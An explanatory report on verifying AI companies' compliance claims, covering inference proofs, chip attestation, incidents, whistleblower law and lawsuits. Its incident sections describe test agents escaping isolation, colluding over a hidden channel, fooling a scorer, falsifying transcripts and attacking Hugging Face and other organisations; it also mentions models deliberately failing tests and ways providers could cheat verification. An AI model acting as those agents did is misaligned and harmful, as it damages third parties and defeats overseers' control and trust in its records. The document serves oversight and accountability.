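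No company will prove every reply at that price, but it doesn't need to. Song suggests committing to all replies and then proving a random 1% of them. With FlashProve's overhead, this would add about 72% to the cost of running the model. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1,000 replies, the chance that the sample would miss all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But a customer who received one of those replies would have only a 1% chance of learning of the swap.

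Proving a test score is already practical for some tests. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second, proving the score on a multiple-choice test with 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 78 minutes on one chip. But FlashProve limits each request to 1,024 tokens, well under 1,000 words, as Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. A test in which an AI agent spends hours trying to break into a network would far exceed that limit.

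### What these proofs leave out

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. Solberg explains that a user can have every token of a reply checked, but against a looser standard, and that a reply the provider has cut short will pass as a shorter reply. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choice among likely tokens that chatbots normally make. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, which built the rival system, though both companies have published their code.

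Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof exposes a little of the model, and after about 19,000 proofs someone could reconstruct all the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, and a company such as OpenAI couldn't use it for its main products.

Both systems also produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one a company would normally run. Graphics chips round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers, so the same request may not give exactly the same result twice. A proof requires a fixed answer, so Sable and FlashProve convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. According to Solberg's figures, the converted model's most likely token differs from the original's about 14% of the time with Sable and 7% to 9% of the time with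 FlashProve. Sable's converted versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. Unless the company also serves the converted model to customers, though, a proven test score applies to a slightly different model from the one they use.

Song's design is meant to prove the original model by checking random samples of the calculation and allowing for rounding. If a provider skips half of the work, each sample has a one-half chance of catching it, and 40 samples leave less than a one in a trillion chance of escape on a single attempt. Because a provider might try 2⁶⁴ times, Song requires 105 samples in each of three categories, 315 in all. To catch a provider that skips a tenth of the work, the same guarantee takes 691 samples per category.

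The default setting uses the smaller number, so a provider that skips slightly less than half of the work can pass every time. Song argues that common cheats, such as switching to a smaller model, would skip more than that. Song is an independent researcher working alone, and at one of its two main settings the prototype has produced complete closed-weight proofs only for models of up to 0.6 billion parameters.

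FlashProve's designers used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that the protocol is sound. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic won't promise that the paper, the formal proof and the running code all describe exactly the same protocol. This further weakness affects most security software. An error in the code that checks proofs could let a false one through, which is more worrying to an outsider than an error in the code that produces them, because checking a proof doesn't require trusting the code that produced it.

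The largest gap for now is that Anthropic tested FlashProve on a model whose weights Meta has published, and customers can't get such a proof for a reply from Claude.

### When a chip signs the result

Hardware attestation replaces most of this mathematics with a signature from a chip, which signs a fingerprint of the software running in its secure enclave. In *Attestable Audits*, the signed statement also includes the test result and fingerprints of the model, the test questions and the scoring code. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log. When a customer later prompts the model, another signature links the reply to the same model and its score.

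Schnabl and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three tests. Their enclave had no graphics chip, so it was slow and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Newer graphics chips have their own protected mode. Song cites measurements in which this mode reduced an Nvidia H100's speed by 3% to 15%, far less than FlashProve's factor of 72.

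The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% with a somewhat different set-up. Their protocol can produce a signed statement that one model is a compressed version of the other. That proves where the compressed model came from, but a customer of the full model still has to judge whether the two behave alike.

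The main drawback of attestation is that an outsider must trust that the manufacturer designed the chip properly and kept its keys safe, and that nobody has physically tampered with it. Tampering is a particular concern because the company making the compliance claim often has the chip in its own building or rents it from a business partner. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's documentation for the H100's protected mode excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, concludes that chip signatures alone are unlikely to be enough when a hostile government controls the data centre. It also reports that current systems are generally unsuitable for the largest models.

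Running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers would let each outsider choose which one to trust, but Schnabl and colleagues note that a flaw in any one chip could then leak the secrets.

A genuine signature also doesn't mean that the signed software is secure. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes two incidents at companies that sell protected AI services. One had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, attackers exploited a flaw in the enclave's software. Volunteers who read that software had noticed part of the problem months earlier but missed the steps that made the attack possible. Publishing the code therefore helps only if someone competent reviews it.

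A regulator with a copy of the weights can check with less computation by rerunning some of the requests and comparing the outputs. Small differences in rounding complicate the comparison, but researchers have found ways to allow for them. Song cites one method that distinguishes a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. The public would still have to trust the regulator.

### Which compliance claims anyone could prove

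A cryptographic proof shows that a stated computation on committed data gives a stated result. Hardware attestation shows roughly the same thing to anyone who trusts the chip and its software. Neither can show that the committed data were complete, that no other system exists, or that the test measures what the rule is about.

A company could commit to a log of ten million requests and prove that its safety filter ran on every one. The proof would still be valid if the company had left another million requests out of the log. The FBI's compliance rate had the same weakness, because auditors could check only the searches that the bureau had logged.

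A proof about one model also gives no information about a second model on another set of computers. Researchers are working on ways to detect hidden activity, such as sensors that measure a data centre's power use. Inspectors could also fill a computer's spare memory with random data and ask for parts of it back, which would leave no room for a secret program. These methods only cover computers that the inspectors know about. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the tools for policing a treaty aren't ready. Its author isn't an expert, but the workshop summary also says that many of the approaches are not yet ready to deploy at scale.

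The third gap is between a test result and safety, and it would exist even if nothing were secret. A perfect proof that a model answered 2% of the questions on a weapons test correctly doesn't show that a score of 2% is safe. The proof would be just as valid if the model had recognised the test and deliberately failed it.

These gaps limit how much even an unbreakable proof should raise an outsider's confidence. Suppose an outsider is 80% confident that a company keeps every model it runs below a danger threshold, and the company proves this for its public model. Every compliant company could do the same, and so could a quarter of violators, because their dangerous model isn't the public one. A compliant company is then four times as likely as a violator to be able to give the proof, so seeing it raises the outsider's confidence to 94%. Making the proof harder to forge wouldn't raise that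 figure further.

In the table below, "yes" means that the mathematics exists, although no company may yet offer such a proof for its largest models.

| Claim | Provable? | What a proof leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This memo existed on the day of release" | Yes | Whether the memo is accurate |
| "The model with this fingerprint scored 2% on this test" | Yes | Whether 2% is low enough |
| "This reply came from the model with this fingerprint" | Yes | Whether anyone has tested or approved that model |
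| "We released the same model that we tested" | Partly | Replies that come without a proof |
| "Our filter checked every request" | Partly | Requests missing from the log |
| "We trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations" | Partly | Training runs that the company didn't disclose |
| "We kept dangerous biology out of the training data" | Partly | Dangerous material that the agreed filter doesn't recognise |
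| "We have no more capable model" | No | Everything on undisclosed computers |
| "Our safeguards are appropriate" | No | What "appropriate" means |
| "The military uses our model only for lawful purposes" | No | What people do with the answers, and what the law allows |

Even the provable claims depend on where the fingerprint came from. Anyone can recompute it from public weights, but a company that keeps its weights secret could commit to a harmless model, prove everything about that model and present it as its main product. Song also cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to a nominally huge model that costs very little to run because most of its weights are zero. Someone outsiders trust has to see the real model once and confirm that the fingerprint belongs to it.

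The best claim to start with is probably that a company released the model it tested. According to the workshop summary, proving which model is running is both technically feasible and commercially useful, since developers want to know if an intruder has tampered with their servers. An auditor such as METR could include in its report the fingerprint of the model it examined, and a customer could compare it with the fingerprint in the proof attached to a reply. If the two differed, the customer would know, without seeing the model's weights, that the auditor's findings might not apply.

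## Evidence that comes out through incidents, whistleblowers and courts

Audits, structured access and cryptographic proofs mostly depend on the claimant's cooperation. Evidence can also come out without it, when a system fails where outsiders can see, an employee reports what the company has kept secret, or a court or regulator demands the company's records.

### Test agents that attacked real systems

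In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, which it believed were isolated from the internet and from each other. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

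| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the public heard | What the developer had believed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 21 July | The agents were isolated |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Before Anthropic's July review | Anthropic, in its own transcripts | 30 July | The models had no internet access |
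| A Claude model enters a fourth system | Before that review | Anthropic, after its first search missed it | 9 September | The model had no internet access |

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the first three cases to a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment, so Anthropic's belief that the models were contained depended partly on that organisation's set-up. In the UK AI Security Institute's August incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the internet access was deliberate.

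The victim of an attack is a good source of evidence because it has its own logs and little reason to protect the developer. OpenAI said the July attack had not affected customer data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement might not have thought to ask whose customers it meant.

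Anthropic deserves credit for finding its cases by searching its own records, but outsiders have to trust the search. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the first search, an automated scan of 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents. The larger search is reassuring if the first scan never covered the missed incident, but less so if the scan covered it and failed to recognise it, because searching more transcripts doesn't fix that problem.

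### What METR could and couldn't examine at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the attack while its own investigation was still under way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, and the third, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

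They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A flaw in the test had given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They worked together to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, though they recognised that this was outside their tasks. Hugging Face thought the intruders wanted the answers to the test, but METR's team, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

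OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit for the team and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in all, and supplied a much fuller set, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts. The extra material led the team to expand and revise its report significantly.

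To check whether the set was complete, the team drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. If OpenAI had left out a fifth of the activity, the team would have found no author for about 20 of them. The team concluded that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Any auditor could use this method to check for missing files if the company keeps two separate records of the same events, but it works less well if the company can edit both.

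The agents had also tampered with the evidence, making about 7% of the transcripts show a different action from the one they took. All the cases the team found were small experiments, but the team couldn't rule out subtler cases. A cryptographic commitment would not have helped, because it protects a record from later changes and these entries were false when the system wrote them.

The researchers needed AI to read so much text in six days, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. In one case, it summarised an agent's conduct without making clear that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. The researchers found several such errors and expect they missed others.

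OpenAI chose the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything non-public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report had more than 100. The team wrote that, apart from redactions it had pointed out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions.

The agreed scope was a bigger limitation. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, whether the planned fixes were adequate and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded the agents' compromise of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a fuller inquiry that would examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and could take weeks or months.

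Boone reported that when California sued, OpenAI pointed to the independent reports it had published. METR's report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it provides almost no evidence on whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises, because the team had agreed not to assess the safeguards. Anthropic later signed an agreement with METR on broader terms for its own four incidents. The inquiry was to last at least eight weeks and cover transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with METR.

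### Whom whistleblower law protects

Hugging Face could notice an attack on its own servers, but only a company's employees can notice that it skipped a test. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

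The company may not punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

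Critics mainly object that late amendments narrowed these provisions. Earlier versions of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. The final text doesn't cover outside evaluators, and it might not cover an engineer who maintains the test servers, even if that engineer is the first to see an agent escape.

The narrowing matters less when the company has broken the law, because California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government or to a superior. It matters most for contractors and for dangers that involve no violation, which may be common because the rules for AI are often weak or vague.

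SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports does not include the public or the press, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. A protected report can therefore start an investigation without outsiders learning anything from it.

Private contracts have also discouraged people from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. The company dropped the provision, and its chief executive said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the provision could have discouraged criticism without being enforced.

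A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people, covering contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with members of both parties in May 2025. It would protect reports about security vulnerabilities and about serious dangers that a company has failed to address, and would let workers who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

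The absence of a whistleblower is also evidence of compliance, and its strength depends on how many people would know about a violation. Suppose an outsider starts out 80% confident in compliance, and each person who knew of a violation would have a 2% chance of making it public within a year, independently of the others. If 50 people would know, there is a 64% chance that at least one would speak out, so a year without a disclosure raises the outsider's confidence to about 92%. If only three would know, it rises to 81%. These figures are invented, and colleagues who fear the same employer don't decide independently, so the silence of 50 employees is probably weaker evidence than calculated here. Still, a claim is safer to believe when many employees would know if it were false than when only a few executives would.

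### Why classified work needs its own channels

An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance who saw the military misuse a model couldn't simply send the prompts to California's attorney general. Giving classified material to someone without clearance can be a federal crime, whatever it reveals. There is good reason for this, since prompts that prove a breach might also identify an intelligence source.

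Congress has created separate reporting routes for intelligence and military contract work. Under a 1998 law, intelligence agency employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. Another law protects employees of military contractors who report wrongdoing to an inspector general, a member of Congress, GAO or the officials who manage the contract.

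The whistleblower law for military contractors covers reports of violations of law, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and similar wrongs connected with a contract, as well as dangers to public health or safety. A lawful use that crossed one of OpenAI's red lines might not fit any of these categories. Officials can also obstruct complaints made through the intelligence agencies' whistleblower process. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld from Congress a complaint that an inspector general had found both credible and urgent. Even when a complaint reaches Congress, the legislators who receive the evidence usually can't make it public.

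### Subpoenas, discovery and protective orders

A state attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena to demand a wide range of records before suing anyone. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), addressed to OpenAI in August, asked for all documents on the July attack, including drafts, and records of any other unauthorised intrusions. It also asked OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and to produce the documents about those concerns.

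The instructions block several common ways to hide evidence. If OpenAI has no documents that match a request, it must say so, which rules out anything like a Glomar response. For each document it withholds as privileged, it must list the author, recipients, date, subject and legal basis, much as in a Vaughn index. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when and why. Whoever compiles the response must also supply an affidavit of compliance, which makes the answer an attested claim.

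A company can still object to a subpoena, negotiate or answer narrowly, and the state may have to ask a judge to enforce it. California served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

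A lawsuit can lead to discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents, send it written questions and question witnesses under oath. A judge can order a party to comply and punish it for refusing. Discovery can therefore produce internal messages that show what managers knew, which no test of a model could reveal. It can't produce records the company never made, and judges limit requests that are irrelevant or too burdensome. Legal privilege still applies, so a lawyer's memo on whether a deployment was lawful may stay secret.

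Most of what discovery produces also stays secret. The judge can issue a protective order, often negotiated by both sides, that restricts who may see confidential documents and how they may use them. Trade secrets sometimes go only to the other side's lawyers and experts. In the copyright cases against OpenAI, for example, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, which were open to the plaintiffs' side but not to the public.

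Without protective orders, companies would fight much harder over every document, because a competitor could learn their secrets by suing. But these orders may also forbid someone who finds proof of a false compliance claim from publishing it.

The public has a better chance of seeing a document once a party files it to support an argument or shows it at trial. A California judge can generally seal such a filing only if an interest overrides the public's right of access, and must seal no more than necessary. Filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for instance, revealed entries from the private diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But many cases settle before trial. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, noted that the states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A settlement may compensate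 people and change a company's conduct but leave the strongest evidence under a protective order.

### Where the cases against OpenAI stand

California filed its suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, so the case has barely begun. The state makes its factual allegations "on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but still has to prove them. Some are much better established than others.

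| Statement | Status |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledges it, and Hugging Face and METR's team found the same |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state reports that OpenAI admitted this to investigators |
| OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies | Allegation |
| OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled the public | Allegation |

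According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the more than 80 incidents. The two figures may not be comparable, because OpenAI might have used a stricter definition for its public list, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Either way, a company's public list gives only a minimum count of its incidents.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, though the court could count each misleading statement instead. The court order would probably matter much more than $400,000 to a company of OpenAI's size.

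On 14 October, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI answered that it has parental controls and other protections for young users. Florida had sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, a claim that discovery could test directly. These complaints are also allegations, and similar ones from nine states aren't nine independent pieces of evidence, because eight of the states coordinated their suits.

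In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and four other companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. It used a power to gather information for a study, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law, so receiving an order is not evidence of a violation. The commission normally keeps its investigations of individual companies confidential. In July 2023 the public learned of an earlier investigation into OpenAI because the commission's demand for documents leaked.

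### What exposed failures reveal about other claims

It is hard to estimate the share of compliance claims that are false from a list of those exposed by incidents, whistleblowers and courts, because nobody compiles a matching list of the claims that were true.

The failures that become public are also unrepresentative. Suppose 200 compliance claims are false. Half hide failures that affect an outsider, which have a 30% chance of exposure, and half hide internal failures, such as a skipped test, which have a 2% chance. The public would learn of about 30 of the first kind and two of the second. Internal failures would then seem rare, even though they were half of the total. The violations known to the surveillance court were a biased sample for the same reason.

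Disclosed incidents are also an unreliable basis for comparing companies, because ranking developers by them would partly penalize those that searched. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins after searching its transcripts, and a company that never searched would have had none to disclose.

A false claim may be sincere. Anthropic says it believed its models had no internet access. A sincere mistake still shows that the company's checks were poor, and poor checks make a report of no violations less informative. Suppose a company honestly reports every violation it finds, and an outsider is initially 80% confident that it complies. If its checks would catch 90% of violations, a report of "none found" raises the outsider's confidence to about 98%. If they would catch only 30%, confidence rises to about 85%. OpenAI had to learn of the July attack from the victim, which is evidence that its monitoring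 was then closer to the 30% case, at least for this kind of failure.

A deliberate falsehood gives outsiders more reason than carelessness does to doubt a company's other claims. A company caught lying about how it monitors test agents might well lie about its biology tests too, whereas poor monitoring alone is little evidence that it misreports those tests. Outsiders therefore need to know whether a failure was deliberate, but they can rarely tell from the incident alone. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI ignored a sign if an employee read an alert and closed it, and missed it if nobody opened the alert. Discovery might settle which happened, but a verdict might not, because California's consumer law can penalise a misleading statement without proof of intent to deceive.
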